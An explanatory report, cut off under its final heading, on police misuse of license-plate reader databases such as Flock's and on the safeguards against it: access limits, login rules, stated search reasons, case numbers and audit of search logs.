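# Search logs, stated reasons and access limits as safeguards against misuse of police license-plate databases

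## Plate-reader databases, their misuse and the controls meant to prevent it

An automated license-plate reader (ALPR) uses a camera and software to read the plates of passing vehicles and store each sighting with its time and place. Police use the stored sightings to find stolen cars, missing people and suspects. Because most people drive their own car to most places, the sightings also show roughly where a particular person has been. Officers in many parts of the United States have used them to follow wives, former girlfriends and romantic rivals. An August 2026 Washington Post investigation, *How rogue officers turned a nationwide camera network into a tool*, counted at least 50 officers whom authorities had charged with or accused of unauthorized use.

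Agencies and vendors typically try to prevent misuse by limiting who can access the database, logging every search with its user, time and reason, and having supervisors review the log. These controls serve quite different purposes, and an agency can have all of them on paper while using few of them.

### How a passing car becomes a record

The California State Auditor's *Automated License Plate Readers* (2020) is out of date on vendors and numbers, but its account of how the readers work still holds. A camera on a light pole or a patrol car photographs every plate in its field of view. Software extracts the plate number from the image and stores it with the picture, date, time and location. It also compares the number with one or more lists of wanted plates, called hot lists, and alerts police to any match.

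The system keeps a record of a plate even when it matches no hot list. In Los Angeles, the auditor found 320 million stored images, of which about 400,000 had matched a hot list when the camera took them. The other 99.9 percent stay in the database for the retention period, the time an agency keeps sightings before deleting them.

Newer systems read plates with machine learning. Langley (2026), who runs Flock Safety, the largest American vendor, describes its process in *Flock Updates Privacy, Accountability, Security, and Transparency Safeguards*. Each read gets a confidence score. The software checks both the plate number and the issuing state against the hot list, and it withholds alerts on low-confidence reads. An officer is then supposed to look at the plate before stopping anyone.

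Police can use the resulting database in three main ways:

- **A plate search** works backward. An officer types a full or partial plate number and gets past sightings of the car. The officer can also ask for every vehicle that passed a certain place at a certain time.
- **A hot list** works forward. Once a plate is on the list, officers get an alert each time a camera picks it up. Flock Safety draws its main list from the FBI's national crime database, with daily updates, and customers can add lists of their own.
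- **A search by appearance** needs no plate at all. Lieberman (2026), in *Vehicle Recognition Software for Investigation-grade LPR*, a Flock product article, lists make, body type, color, decals, roof racks and toolboxes among the searchable traits. Flock's competitor Motorola Solutions offers much the same thing in plain English: Tice (2025) gives "red sedan with a bumper sticker" as a sample query.

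Officers can abuse hot lists as well as searches. According to The Washington Post, a Florida deputy put a young actress on a watch list in a plate-reader tool called Guardian, then nearly caused a head-on crash while speeding to stop her. Authorities arrested him in March 2026. A review of how officers use the system therefore has to cover list entries too.

Plate readers are becoming harder to distinguish from ordinary video surveillance. Stanley, a policy analyst at the American Civil Liberties Union, describes Flock Safety's plan to let police request live feeds or 15-second clips from its plate readers. Many larger departments run a real-time crime center, a room where staff watch camera feeds, emergency calls and plate alerts together, and Flock sells software that serves as a hub for this. Its FreeForm tool searches video and plate images with one typed description. 404 Media's *How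 Cops Use Flock to Track People, Not Cars* found that police have used the tool at least hundreds of times to look for people, with queries such as "person on skateboard". The company's *Flock FreeForm* page lists access permissions and audit logs for this tool too, but a description is harder for a reviewer to check than a plate because it has no registration to look up.

### The size of the systems

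Flock told The Washington Post that it has 140,000 active users and more than 120,000 cameras in more than 6,000 communities, and that the cameras record 20 billion plate scans a month. *Clocking Flock*, an August 2026 article in the trade magazine *Security Management*, reports that 7,000 of the more than 17,000 law-enforcement agencies in the United States are Flock customers.

Vendors don't publish camera locations, so outside counts depend on volunteers. SlashGear's *How Many Flock Cameras Are In The US?* (2026) reports that one volunteer map, DeFlock, showed 133,607 plate readers in August 2026, about 82 percent of them Flock's. That is about 110,000 Flock cameras, and the map is probably incomplete, so the company's own figure looks believable.

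Flock's main competitors are Motorola, Axon (whose Fleet 3 cameras are mounted in patrol cars) and Leonardo (which makes the ELSAG system). A department may use several vendors. 404 Media's *LAPD Regularly Pulled Over Innocent People* describes an inspector general's report on the Los Angeles police, who had nearly 2,000 readers from Motorola, Flock and Axon. Those cameras read plates 210.5 million times in August and September 2025. The department let its Flock contract expire in the summer of 2026.

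Flock's growth has since slowed. ABC News' *Flock Safety cuts 28% of workforce, vows new safeguards* (2026) reports that the company cut 391 jobs, about 28 percent of its staff, in December 2026. Flock also promised to release a new product within weeks to prevent misuse, but did not say how it would work.

An officer's access to plate data depends less on the local cameras than on network sharing, a setting that lets other agencies search an agency's data. Through it, police in a town with a dozen cameras, or none, can search data from thousands.

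### Kinds of improper search

A search is improper if law or agency policy does not allow its purpose. The known cases fall roughly into four kinds, each of which leaves different traces.

Stalking is the best-documented form of misuse. In Georgia, a small-town police chief looked up the plates of his former girlfriend and her teenage daughter roughly 600 times, The Washington Post found. State agents arrested him on charges that included stalking and plate-reader misuse, and he died before trial. Fortune (2026) reports the arrest of a Florida officer over more than 700 unauthorized searches for his estranged wife's car in 21 months. In North Carolina, police arrested an officer accused of tracking her boyfriend's ex-wife, according to ABC News' *Officer allegedly used Flock license plate cameras to track boyfriend's ex-wife* (2026). These cases tend to involve repeated searches, which a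 reviewer can look for.

Searches made out of curiosity or as a favor are often less sinister, and there may be only a few of them. The Institute for Justice's *The IJ Database of ALPR Abuse* (2026), a public list kept by a law firm that is suing two cities over their plate readers, includes several examples from Georgia. A Hall County deputy resigned after running ten searches for a co-worker who had no access to the system. Tift County demoted a deputy for running searches on himself.

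Some officers pass the data to outsiders. The same list includes a Florida state trooper arrested after he sent plate-reader data to other people over Snapchat, and a San Jose officer fired for allegedly tracking a domestic-violence victim on behalf of her abuser. Prosecutors did not charge the San Jose officer. In these cases the search may look much like any other, and the harm comes from sharing the result.

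The fourth kind is official work for a forbidden purpose. Henrico County, Virginia, took away its fire marshals' access after a review because state law bars them from using the system. Eric Atstupenas, a lawyer for the Massachusetts police chiefs' association, told Security Management that immigration searches and an out-of-state abortion investigation had included cameras in states whose laws forbid such uses. A filter on the reason field has a fair chance of stopping these searches, because the officer may believe the search is legitimate and type the true reason. It is less likely to stop someone tracking an ex-wife, who has a strong motive to type a false one.

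Camera errors belong in a separate category, although the Institute for Justice includes them in its list of 279 incidents. FOX 9's *Flock camera error leads to Minnesota car reviewer being swarmed by cops* reports that police stopped a car reviewer in a test vehicle whose plate resembled one reported missing in Los Angeles. Flock says its readers capture 93 percent of plates accurately, and the station calculated from this that about 1.4 billion reads a month could give police missing or bad information. That number overstates the danger of a wrongful stop, since a misread has to match a hot list and pass the confidence filter before it can cause one. Langley puts the error rate at under nine per million alerts, but he counts only reported errors.

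A correctly read plate can also trigger a false alert if the list is wrong. In the two months that the Los Angeles inspector general studied, officers accepted 161 alerts as correct plate matches and later learned that the cars were not stolen, often because a recovered car was still on the list. These errors can lead officers to draw their guns on innocent people. CBS News' *When license plate readers get it wrong* verified more than a dozen wrongful-stop and misuse cases, including that of two brothers whom officers held at gunpoint in 2018. Requiring case numbers or auditing search logs would not prevent these errors, because an officer who responds to a bad alert has not searched the database for a private reason. More accurate plate readers, more current lists and a careful look at the plate would help prevent them.

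### One search, from login to review

Controls can block a search, discourage an officer from trying it, reveal it afterward, or prove who made it. Most do more than one of these, but few do any completely. Suppose an officer investigating a garage break-in has a plate number from a neighbor's doorbell camera.

Flock has required multi-factor authentication at login, meaning a second proof of identity besides the password, since the beginning of August 2026. This blocks outsiders and makes log entries more useful as evidence, since an entry is good evidence only if one person uses each account. Atstupenas recommends that agencies give each user an individual account and shut it off when that person leaves.

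The system then checks what the account may do. Under role-based access, each account gets only the functions that the holder's job needs. This is a blocking control, but it restricts users by role, and the software can't tell whether an officer with a valid account is looking for a burglar or an ex-wife. The Georgia chief and the Florida officer both searched through their own departments' access. An account can also permit searches that its holder has no authority to make. At the University of Georgia's police department, an IT employee with administrator access had a reason to be in the system but no authority to investigate. He ran 85 unauthorized searches about a theft at a private business and a hit-and-run involving his wife, ABC News reports.

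The next safeguard is the stated reason, the purpose an officer must type or pick before the search runs. Nobody has to approve it, and the officer needs no warrant. In California the officer must also choose an offense type from a menu, and Flock Safety (2026) told police agencies there by email that its filter blocks any search whose text contains listed words about immigration or reproductive health care. Without a filter, the reason field mostly acts as a deterrent, since an officer with a private motive has to put a lie in writing, and some will do so. The Washington Post describes a criminal complaint that accuses a Wisconsin officer of checking whether his girlfriend had gone to an abortion clinic and labeling his searches as "welfare" checks. Prosecutors charged him with misconduct in public office, and he pleaded not guilty.

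Requiring a police case or incident number makes it riskier to lie about the reason for a search, because a reviewer can compare the search with a separate record. Flock made this requirement an optional setting in July 2025. Langley says the company will apply it to all police searches by the end of 2026, except emergency searches, which will each go to an administrator for review.

When the search runs, the system records it in the search log, also called an audit log. Flock says in *Flock on Austin's path for safer public tech*, sponsored content on Axios, that nobody can edit these logs. The entry below is invented, including the town, officer and case. The fields in real logs vary.

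| Field | Invented entry |
|---|---|
| User | Officer 417, patrol |
| Agency | Exampleton Police Department |
| Time | October 14, 2026, 11:52 p.m. |
| Search | Plate ABC 1234, past 30 days |
| Cameras searched | 12 own, 1,460 shared |
| Offense type | Burglary |
| Stated reason | Suspect vehicle, garage break-in |
| Case number | 26-01873 |

With this entry, a supervisor can open case 26-01873 and check whether it is a burglary, whether Officer 417 worked on it and whether the plate appears in the report. If the officer had left out the case number and typed only "investigation", as many real users do, the supervisor would know who searched and when but would have little to check the reason against. The entry doesn't name the car's owner, so a supervisor who doesn't recognize the plate would have to look up the registration to find out that the car belongs to the officer's former wife.

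Reviewing logged searches afterward is meant to reveal misuse. In a sample audit, a supervisor reads only some of the searches. In automated flagging, software scans the whole log for unusual patterns, such as repeated searches for one car, and alerts a supervisor. A search that either method identifies as questionable may still be proper. The Hall County sheriff's office reviewed 758 searches and marked 85 for scrutiny, but some of the 85 were part of homicide and stolen-car investigations, according to ABC News.

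Reviewing search logs is also supposed to deter misuse, and Atstupenas thinks this depends more on officers being certain that someone reads the logs than on how harsh the penalty is. If he is right, a log that nobody opens deters little, though investigators can still use it once a victim complains. Even then, it proves only that an account searched for a plate at a given time. To show why, investigators need other evidence, such as the text messages in the Wisconsin case, in which the officer allegedly told the woman he had verified that she had not gone to the clinic.

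Langley told The Washington Post that misuse is inevitable and that Flock's job is to give agencies the means to catch it after the fact. Eva Galperin of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, also calls abuse inevitable, but she says that this approach, together with poor supervision by police leaders, has done little to protect women from abusive officers. Flock has since announced an automatic lockout that will suspend a user whose searches meet set criteria for abnormal behavior until an administrator has reviewed them. The lockout would block some searches, but only after the officer has run enough of them to look abnormal.

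## Deciding who may search and removing access in time

A police agency can prevent some improper searches by giving accounts only to people who need them and closing those accounts when the need ends. To do this, the agency lists the jobs that need plate data, decides what each kind of account can do, trains people before letting them in, and gives each person a separate login with a second proof of identity. It also suspends access while someone is on leave or under investigation, and closes the account when the person leaves. Little of this needs new technology, and some of the known failures are clerical, such as resignation paperwork that arrived after the employee had left.

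Role-based access follows the principle security specialists call least privilege. Police tend to call it "need to know, right to know", meaning that a person's duties must require the information and the rules must entitle the person to it.

### The 2020 audit of four California agencies

The California State Auditor made one of the few detailed checks of plate-reader accounts. Its numbers date from 2019, so they are history, but they show how loosely agencies can run these systems. The auditor measured four agencies against five safeguards, which it took from a state manual and from the security policy of the FBI's Criminal Justice Information Services Division (CJIS):

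- A supervisor approves each new account.
- Training comes before access.
- The agency suspends inactive accounts.
- Users of inactive accounts train again before they get access back.
- The agency deletes accounts when employees leave.

| Agency | People with access | Safeguards missing |
|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles Police Department | 13,000 | Supervisor approval, training first, suspending inactive accounts, retraining |
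| Sacramento County Sheriff's Office | 539 | Supervisor approval |
| Fresno Police Department | 231 | Supervisor approval, training first, retraining, deleting accounts on departure |
| Marin County Sheriff's Office | 38 | Supervisor approval, retraining |

Los Angeles had so many users because its IT division put the plate-reader software on every computer it assigned to staff, whatever their job. The number of users is therefore a poor measure of how many people needed plate data.

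The administrators in Los Angeles and Marin saw no need for supervisors to approve accounts because users could already see criminal justice records, which the administrators considered more confidential than plate sightings. The auditor disagreed, because plate readers record drivers regardless of criminal history, and a user could combine months of sightings with other sources to learn about someone's politics or religion. Later cases support the auditor's view. Many of the people whom officers allegedly tracked were former wives and girlfriends, who had no reason to appear in a criminal file. But the administrators were right that older databases carry a similar risk. The auditor cites a news report that the California Highway Patrol investigated 11 cases of database misuse in 2018, including three in which officers improperly looked up plates in a state records system.

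It is less clear how far the FBI's policy binds an agency that stores only plate sightings. The auditor treated the policy as a model of reasonable security for plate data in general. The auditor also warned that Los Angeles and Sacramento had added names, birth dates and criminal charges to their systems, and that some of these additions might count as criminal justice information, which needs its own level of protection.

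The auditor told all four agencies to review their accounts by April 2020 and to adopt proper procedures for granting and managing them by August. Fresno's administrator agreed that the department's account safeguards were inadequate. Sacramento replied that it had already begun making many of the changes, and Marin disputed several of them. Los Angeles took longer. The California State Auditor's *Report 2019-118 Recommendation 24 Responses* shows that the department blamed delays on the pandemic and the unrest after George Floyd's death, and adopted a plate-reader policy in December 2020. The policy requires the system to record the username behind every search, and the auditor rated Recommendation 24 fully implemented. But that recommendation was about search logs, so the rating doesn't show whether Los Angeles closed any of the 13,000 accounts.

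### Listing the jobs that need access

An agency has to decide which jobs require plate data before it decides who may search it. The City of Bloomington, Indiana, limits access to sworn officers and data analysts and requires them to be trained first. That rule is easy to apply, and it would exclude some people accused of misusing plate readers elsewhere. SouthGATV's *Former Echols County Sheriff’s Office employee arrested on multiple charges* (2026) describes a sheriff's office secretary in Georgia, a job that seems unlikely to require plate searches, who faces eight counts of misusing plate data and two of stalking.

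It is harder to decide whether dispatchers should have access. They take emergency calls and may be the first to hear that a car is missing, so an agency could reasonably give them access. But the Institute for Justice lists two dispatchers in Cheektowaga, New York, whom the town suspended for allegedly tracking a fellow employee, and a 911 dispatcher in Mansfield, Ohio, who resigned after using Flock cameras to find a woman and ask for her phone number. An agency could let dispatchers receive hot-list alerts but not search past sightings, which would probably be enough for most of their work.

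How often staff have searched a database is a good test of whether they need access to it. Sacramento County's welfare department once paid for access to plate data to investigate fraud. According to the California State Auditor, the department found that its investigators rarely searched the data, ended the program in 2018 and deleted the user accounts, keeping only the administrator's account open for internal review. A police department could check every year how often staff in each job title search.

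### Separating the roles

Under role-based access, the agency also decides what each account can do. Four roles cover most of the work, and different people should hold them where staffing allows.

**Searchers** look up past sightings. Most users need only this and the alerts.

**Hot-list editors** add and remove wanted plates. A mistaken entry can cause repeated stops, because every camera that reads the plate sends a new alert. According to the Institute for Justice, police repeatedly pulled over three Colorado drivers because officers had put their plates on a hot list by mistake. Editors also have to delete old lists. The California State Auditor found that Marin had kept an expired list of sex offenders for five years because its staff assumed the software would remove it. Expired lists trigger no alerts, but they leave sensitive information in the system.

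**Administrators** open and close accounts and change settings. This role needs the most care because administrators control everyone else's access. In Richmond, Virginia, the administrator gave an account to a federal firearms analyst, who ran immigration searches that department policy forbade, according to the Institute for Justice. Administrators who aren't investigators don't need to search at all. If the University of Georgia police had withheld search access from their IT employee, he could have maintained the system without being able to look into a hit-and-run involving his wife.

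Ideally, the people who review the search log have no search account of their own. When Fresno and Marin began checking searches after the state audit had started, they gave the job to people who were also users, which the California State Auditor called a conflict of interest. *Mayor Demands Restrictions on Milwaukee's Flock Cameras* (Jannene, 2026) reports that prosecutors in Milwaukee charged a detective with misconduct in July 2026 for allegedly using Flock to track two people. The department had assigned the same detective to investigate another officer's misuse of the system.

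A department with ten officers can't staff four separate roles, and its chief may hold several of them. In Creve Coeur, Illinois, the chief and deputy chief resigned after allegedly using the cameras to track the chief's former wife, who was seeking an order of protection against him. According to the Institute for Justice, the chief also allegedly told other officers to track her. An agency that small probably needs an outside reviewer, since few officers would report their own chief.

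### Training before access

Training should tell users what the agency's policy allows, what has changed in it and what the law forbids. The California State Auditor also called for training on privacy and data security, including what officers may add to the system, with regular refreshers for active users. In 2019 Los Angeles offered a class, but the detective who taught it confirmed that staff could access the system without taking it. Fresno's policy encouraged training but did not require it.

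After a misuse case in early 2026, Milwaukee police cut off the department's Flock users in February and required them to complete training and sign a user agreement to regain access, according to TMJ4's *Milwaukee police announce changes to license plate reader system amid misuse concerns*. The agreement puts officers on notice that they must use the system properly. Its main value may be that an officer who has signed it can't easily claim later not to have known the rules.

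No published study seems to compare misuse among trained and untrained users, or before and after an agency introduced training. The California audit called for training but didn't measure its effect. Milwaukee's experience doesn't show whether training reduces misuse either, because the department cut the number of users and changed its monthly audits at about the same time. A large department could test this fairly cheaply by training its districts in random order and comparing the share of questionable searches in each, although it would have to give the untrained districts access in the meantime.

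Without such a study, the cases suggest where training is most likely to help. Some officers seem to have misjudged what counts as police work. The Institute for Justice lists an officer in Palos Park, Illinois, accused of searching for his own cars, and one in Columbus, Ohio, who used Flock to investigate the other driver in a crash he had been in. A San Francisco officer got images of a relative's stolen car and posted them on Instagram. Police in Dunwoody, Georgia, fired an officer who had allegedly looked up a man her colleague was seeing, after the colleague asked her to because of safety worries. An hour of training on examples like these might have prevented some of those searches. It would probably have done much less to stop the former deputy in Jackson County, Indiana, who allegedly looked up his ex-girlfriend's plate more than 2,000 times, since he is unlikely to have thought this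 was allowed.

### One person, one login

A log entry is good evidence of who ran a search only if each account has one user. In Indianapolis, prosecutors charged an officer who allegedly used another officer's Flock credentials to track his former wife more than 1,000 times, according to the Institute for Justice. The log would have listed those searches under the colleague's name, so a reviewer relying on it alone would have been looking at the wrong officer. If the searches had no obvious link to the colleague's life, they might have passed for ordinary work.

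Some officers also knowingly share their logins. Louisville police disciplined a detective for violating city policy by sharing his Flock login with a federal Drug Enforcement Administration agent. The detective came under investigation again in September 2026 for allegedly searching for a colleague's vehicle. Even when the borrower has a proper purpose, the log records the wrong person, and the agency has no chance to decide whether the borrower should have access.

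Multi-factor authentication makes it harder to use a colleague's login, because someone who has guessed or overheard the password also needs a second proof, such as a code sent to the colleague's phone. A willing colleague can still supply that proof, so the measure works much better against stolen logins than shared ones. It isn't clear whether the login in the Indianapolis case was stolen or shared. Many of the alleged searches now coming to light also predate Flock's multi-factor requirement.

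Agencies can do more through discipline to deter account holders from willingly lending their logins. If policy makes them answerable for every search under their name, they risk being disciplined for what the borrower does. The policy needs an exception for officers whose credentials were stolen, provided they report the theft.

### Suspending access during leave and investigations

Suspending an officer's account during leave should be the easiest rule to follow, because the officer has no police work to do and the agency doesn't have to decide whether the officer has done anything wrong. The Institute for Justice lists an officer in Akron, Ohio, who could still search the Flock network while on leave after fatally shooting a 15-year-old, and again while suspended over sexual assault allegations. He is under criminal investigation for the searches. The city has since fired him over the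 shooting, not the searches. Police1's *Ohio city fires officer in fatal OIS, pays $4.75M to family* (2026) reports that the mayor cited policy violations, including failure to properly render aid.

These periods can be long. Signal Akron's *Police union says Akron intends to fire Davon Fields* reports that the disciplinary process was still under way more than 600 days after the shooting. A department that waits for a case to end before restricting the officer's account could leave it open for most of two years.

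Leave and suspension shouldn't be the only triggers for removing access. In Shively, Kentucky, an officer allegedly searched for his child's mother thousands of times in early 2026, even though she had an order of protection against him. He faces criminal charges. A Riverside County, California, deputy allegedly tracked a friend of his former fiancée after he was arrested for kidnapping the fiancée, and a jury convicted him of multiple charges in December 2025. Arrests and protective orders are public records, so an agency can act on them without its own investigation. But a court may not tell an officer's employer about an order, so departments could require officers to report these orders and could also check court records for any that go unreported.

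Complaints are harder because some will be false or trivial. Atstupenas, the Massachusetts police chiefs' lawyer, told Security Management that a department that detects misuse should suspend the officer's access pending an investigation. Twelve of Milwaukee's 15 council members asked for much the same in August 2026, according to Jannene, but only where there was credible evidence of intentional misuse. A low threshold for suspension makes sense because a wrongly suspended detective loses some time, while an officer who keeps access can keep tracking the person who complained or find out where that person has gone to hide.

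### Closing accounts on departure

In Georgia, an employee of the Effingham County sheriff's office left to become an investigator for the local district attorney, but the sheriff's office did not close the employee's Flock account. According to the Georgia Bureau of Investigation (GBI, 2026), the former employee used it more than 60 times between June 15 and July 5, 2026, for purposes unrelated to law enforcement. An internal audit found the searches, and the sheriff's office called in the GBI on July 9. State agents arrested the investigator later that month on charges that included stalking and misuse of a plate-reader system. The Institute for Justice reports that a former Oakland County deputy in Michigan is under investigation over similar allegations.

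The California State Auditor had described this risk six years earlier, and its findings help explain how accounts stay open after employees leave. The Sacramento sheriff's office listed departing staff every two weeks, and its IT staff generally closed their accounts soon after receiving the list. But one employee didn't appear on it until 46 days after leaving, because people sometimes handed in their resignation papers late. Even when the paperwork is on time, an account can stay open for up to 14 days until the next list. In Marin, the administrator relied on a department-wide email about each departure and compared accounts with the staff list every few months. One account stayed open for two months after its owner resigned, and the administrator closed it only when the auditors pointed it out. Because both systems ran on the web, a former employee could have logged in from a computer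 at home.

Los Angeles did better at removing access than on any other point. Its network manager described an automated process that deleted a person's plate-reader account along with their general network access, although the auditors didn't test it. This is probably the best design because nobody has to remember a separate step, but it works only if the plate-reader login depends on the network login. Where it doesn't, the person who collects a departing officer's badge and gun could close the account on the same day.

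Suspending inactive accounts is a useful secondary safeguard against forgotten logins, but it wouldn't have prevented the Effingham searches, because regular use keeps an account active. Comparing the user list with the payroll would have identified the account used for them, and an agency can do that every week.

Two complications make it easy to miss an account:

- **Several systems.** Wauwatosa Police Department's *Automated License Plate Reader (ALPR) Systems* (2026), a Wisconsin procedure, covers readers from both Axon and Flock. Milwaukee has three systems, and the local newsroom Milwaukee NNS reports that police confirmed only after the mayor's announcement that new limits on Flock would apply to the other two as well. An agency that closes only the Flock account may leave a departing officer with another way in.
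- **Several employers.** Croft (2026), in *Flock camera abuse allegations mount after company rolls out audit tool*, describes a former Polk County, Georgia, officer who had access to another town's Flock system through her work on a drug task force. She faces four misdemeanor charges over searches in 2024 and 2025. Access like this needs an end date tied to the assignment, because the department that issued the account may not hear when the officer changes jobs.

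### Officers who need access for their work

Role limits don't prevent misuse by an officer whose job requires plate data, because a proper search and an improper one can differ only in the reason for them. The jobs that most need access also give people the most practice at searching and the most cover, since one more search hardly stands out among hundreds. Any sensible role limit would have given a criminal intelligence analyst supervisor access, but police in Athens, Georgia, fired one who had allegedly searched for his former wife's car over several months. FOX 5 Atlanta's *Athens-Clarke County police fire employee over alleged Flock camera misuse* reports that the department started investigating after she complained.

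Milwaukee has gone further than most departments in cutting access. Prosecutors charged an officer there in February 2026 over 179 searches for a partner and the partner's ex, and he later pleaded guilty to misconduct in public office. TMJ4's *MPD cuts off most officers' access to license plate reader database* reports that about 600 officers had access before the case. Jannene reports that the department said in May that it had cut users from about 370 to 100. The two starting figures may differ because they describe different points in the process. At the end of August the mayor announced that only supervisors could search.

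If every user were equally likely to misuse the system, a cut from 370 accounts to 100 would remove about 73 percent of the risk. The real reduction is probably smaller, because the people who keep their accounts are the ones who search most. The drawback is that detectives must now find a supervisor before they can look for a getaway car. The Milwaukee police union supports safeguards but argues that officers should have the tools they need. There don't seem to be public figures on how many cases the change has slowed or lost, so it is hard to say whether the lower risk justifies the limits on access.

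People without an account can also ask someone who has one. In Hall County, Georgia, a deputy resigned after asking a co-worker to run searches on people she knew, according to the Institute for Justice, and the deputy who ran ten searches for a colleague without access also resigned. In Colleton County, South Carolina, the sheriff's office fired a lieutenant over 62 unauthorized searches he allegedly ran for his spouse and other people he knew. Fewer accounts mean fewer people to ask, but each remaining user will get more requests, most of them legitimate. Milwaukee's supervisors now have to judge every request, which could be a strong check if they ask for the case behind each one instead of running any plate they are given.

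Rank doesn't guarantee good conduct either. The same list includes a lieutenant in Joliet, Illinois, whom the police fired and prosecutors charged after he allegedly tracked a female officer 153 times. In Sharonville, Ohio, a lieutenant admitted to 29 searches for someone he knew and now faces a felony charge. An Idaho sheriff searched for his wife's vehicle hundreds of times. The state's attorney general concluded that the sheriff had committed no crime, and the sheriff retired in April 2026, two years before his term ended.

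## Requiring a reason for every search

Even when an agency is careful about who gets an account, some officers who need access for their work may also use it to look up a former wife. Most agencies therefore require officers to give a reason before a search runs. This helps only if officers know which purposes the agency allows and if the entry contains something a supervisor can check. Search logs from around the United States suggest that many agencies have met neither condition.

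### What counts as a police purpose

Most agencies forbid officers to use any police database for personal purposes, Max Isaacs of the New York University School of Law's Policing Project told The Washington Post. That ban covers stalking, but it leaves unclear whether a school police officer may look up a pupil's parents. To settle such cases, an agency needs a list of permitted uses.

The Oceanside Police Department in California requires every search to relate to an active call for service or investigation, under its *Flock Search Procedure Update* (2025). Officers choose from five purposes: a criminal investigation, a stolen vehicle or plate, a missing or at-risk person, a safety lookout notice, and training.

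Flock's contracts give much less guidance. According to *"Official Police Business Only" Now Covers City Planning*, van Pelt's post on a website that publishes police search logs and is very critical of Flock, the company's 2023 terms limited use to gathering evidence for possible criminal investigations. The May 2025 terms allow any "legitimate public safety and/or business purpose". Flock's menu of search purposes has included city planning and traffic analysis. With terms this broad, nearly any official search is allowed unless the agency's own policy forbids it.

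Some agencies' searches don't seem to match how they say they use the system. The sheriff's department in Waukesha County, Wisconsin, has said it does not use Flock for general surveillance or traffic enforcement, but the Wisconsin Examiner found "surveillance" and "traffic offense" among its logged reasons. The single word "surveillance" is too vague to show whether anyone broke the rules, since it might mean watching a suspect in a criminal case.

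Four uses are hard to classify even when the officer is honest about them.

Tift County, Georgia, demoted a deputy for searching his own license plate, and he also lost his access to sensitive databases. Strictness makes some sense even for such a seemingly harmless search, because families share cars and a search on a car registered to an officer can show where his wife drove it. An agency loses almost nothing by banning these searches, since a colleague can look for an officer's car if it is stolen.

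Police need to run test searches, for example to check that a new camera works, but testing is also a convenient excuse for misuse. The Idaho sheriff who searched for his wife's car told the state's attorney general that he was checking the system's reliability, according to The Washington Post. The searches, several on some days, began soon after a prosecutor had complained about him to the attorney general's office. Oceanside lets officers enter "Training" as both the reason and the case number, which leaves reviewers with no separate record to check. An agency could avoid the problem by requiring officers to test and train on the plates of its own patrol cars.

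School-residency checks are official work, but most cities didn't expect to be buying license-plate readers for them. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) analyzed millions of logged Flock searches and found that school police in Buford, Georgia, ran more than 375 between January 2025 and March 2026 to verify where pupils lived, which was more than half of all their searches. The district defends the practice, saying that it is highly sought after and has continuing trouble with residency fraud. Police in Delhi Township, Ohio, ran 35 searches about pupils in three months and told EFF that they were investigating forms they already believed to be false. The Ohio explanation is stronger because it starts from suspicion of a particular family, though the department didn't say how much evidence it required.

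Job background checks raise a similar problem. Police in Little Elm, Texas, ran ten searches across the camera systems of 6,306 customers and gave the reason as "EMPLOYMENT". Texas City police logged three searches as "pre employment background". An applicant may have agreed to a background check without expecting it to include a record of where they had driven. But the label can mislead. The police chief in Davidson, North Carolina, told EFF that an entry reading "Employment Background" was poorly worded, and that the search concerned a possible protective order violation that had come up during a check.

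EFF also found 26 agencies that had run searches because of noise complaints, some of them across more than 6,500 networks. How far a search reaches seems almost as important as its purpose. A city might reasonably let officers check its own cameras for a car with an illegal exhaust, but there is little reason to look for that car in another state. Few policies seem to limit a search's reach according to its purpose.

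Officers in these cases mostly entered the real reason for their searches, which allowed outsiders to object. The reason field was useful even though it didn't block any searches. A city council or school board should decide whether police run residency checks at all, but it can do so only if someone tells it about the checks.

### Four designs for the reason field

Suppose again that an officer is looking for a car from a garage break-in. The software can ask for the reason in four ways.

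| Design | Cost to the officer | What a reviewer gets | How an untrue entry would show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free text | A few seconds, or one keystroke | Anything from a full stop to a full explanation | Mostly through outside evidence, such as a complaint or text messages |
| Drop-down list | A few seconds | Uniform categories to count and compare | Mostly through outside evidence, since a false choice looks like a true one |
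| Required case number | Finding the number, or opening an incident first | A separate record to read | The case doesn't exist, or has nothing to do with the plate or the officer, once someone looks |
| Case number checked automatically | The same, plus some wrongly refused searches | Confirmation that the case exists, and perhaps that it fits the search | Software rejects an invented number at once; a real but unrelated one shows only if the software also compares details |

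A free-text field lets an honest officer explain an unusual search, but it also accepts any entry. The American Civil Liberties Union's response to Flock's promised changes, *Despite New Updates, Flock's Creepy Cameras Remain Major Civil Liberties Threat* (2026), notes that officers ran searches after entering "hehehe" as the reason.

Officers can also enter far too much information as the reason for a search. In *Flock Tells Customers to Disable Nationwide Lookup After Public Records Expose Search*, van Pelt reports that the typical reason is seven characters long, but describes a Houston entry that gave a person's name, birth date, phone number and criminal history. The search sent all of this to more than 3,000 networks. A length limit on the reason field would prevent the worst of these disclosures.

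A drop-down list produces tidier records. *Offense Type Dropdown* (Thomas, 2025) describes Flock's version, which uses offense categories from the FBI's national crime-reporting system. Officers must pick one or more categories, and anyone who picks "Other" has to type an explanation. An agency's administrator can remove most categories that the agency doesn't want to allow. The list helps prevent searches that officers don't realize are forbidden, because they can see that their purpose isn't on it.

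Making officers choose a reason from a menu does very little to prevent lying. The ACLU objects that the menu gives officers a list of acceptable answers whether or not they are accurate, and this seems right. The menu may even make careless or dishonest searches harder to spot, because a reviewer could notice and question a typed "." but "Burglary" chosen from a menu looks like any other entry.

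Unlike a stated reason, a case number refers to a record that someone created for a purpose other than the search. Oceanside also accepts incident numbers, which the dispatch system usually assigns when a call arrives, so officers can search before a report is finished. Lying about a case number also leaves patterns. Kantra (2026), writing for the consumer-technology site Techlicious, gives the example of an officer who searches for one plate under several case numbers, which Flock's monitoring software can flag.

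Without a check on its contents, a required case-number box is a second free-text field, where officers can enter something other than a case number. Oceanside's bulletin forbids officers to type "Investigation" in the box, which suggests that the software would accept it. Van Pelt describes someone pasting a report on a fatal hit-and-run into a case-number box.

The remaining option is an automatic check, which would compare the case number with the agency's records before the search runs. The necessary connections exist in some places. Mark43, which sells police dispatch and records software, advertises a link that brings its live data into Flock's platform, with Scottsdale, Arizona, among the users. But Mark43 describes the link as a way to share data and doesn't mention checking case numbers. Langley's August 2026 announcement of mandatory case codes doesn't mention it either.

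A simple automatic check would confirm that the case number exists, which would catch invented numbers and typing errors. A thorough one would also compare the offense type, assigned officer and plate with the case record. It should probably warn a supervisor about mismatches rather than block the search, because officers often look up a plate before anyone has added it to the report, and detectives help with each other's cases. Small departments without a connected records system would need another arrangement, as would officers on task forces whose cases are in another agency's files.

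### What officers have entered

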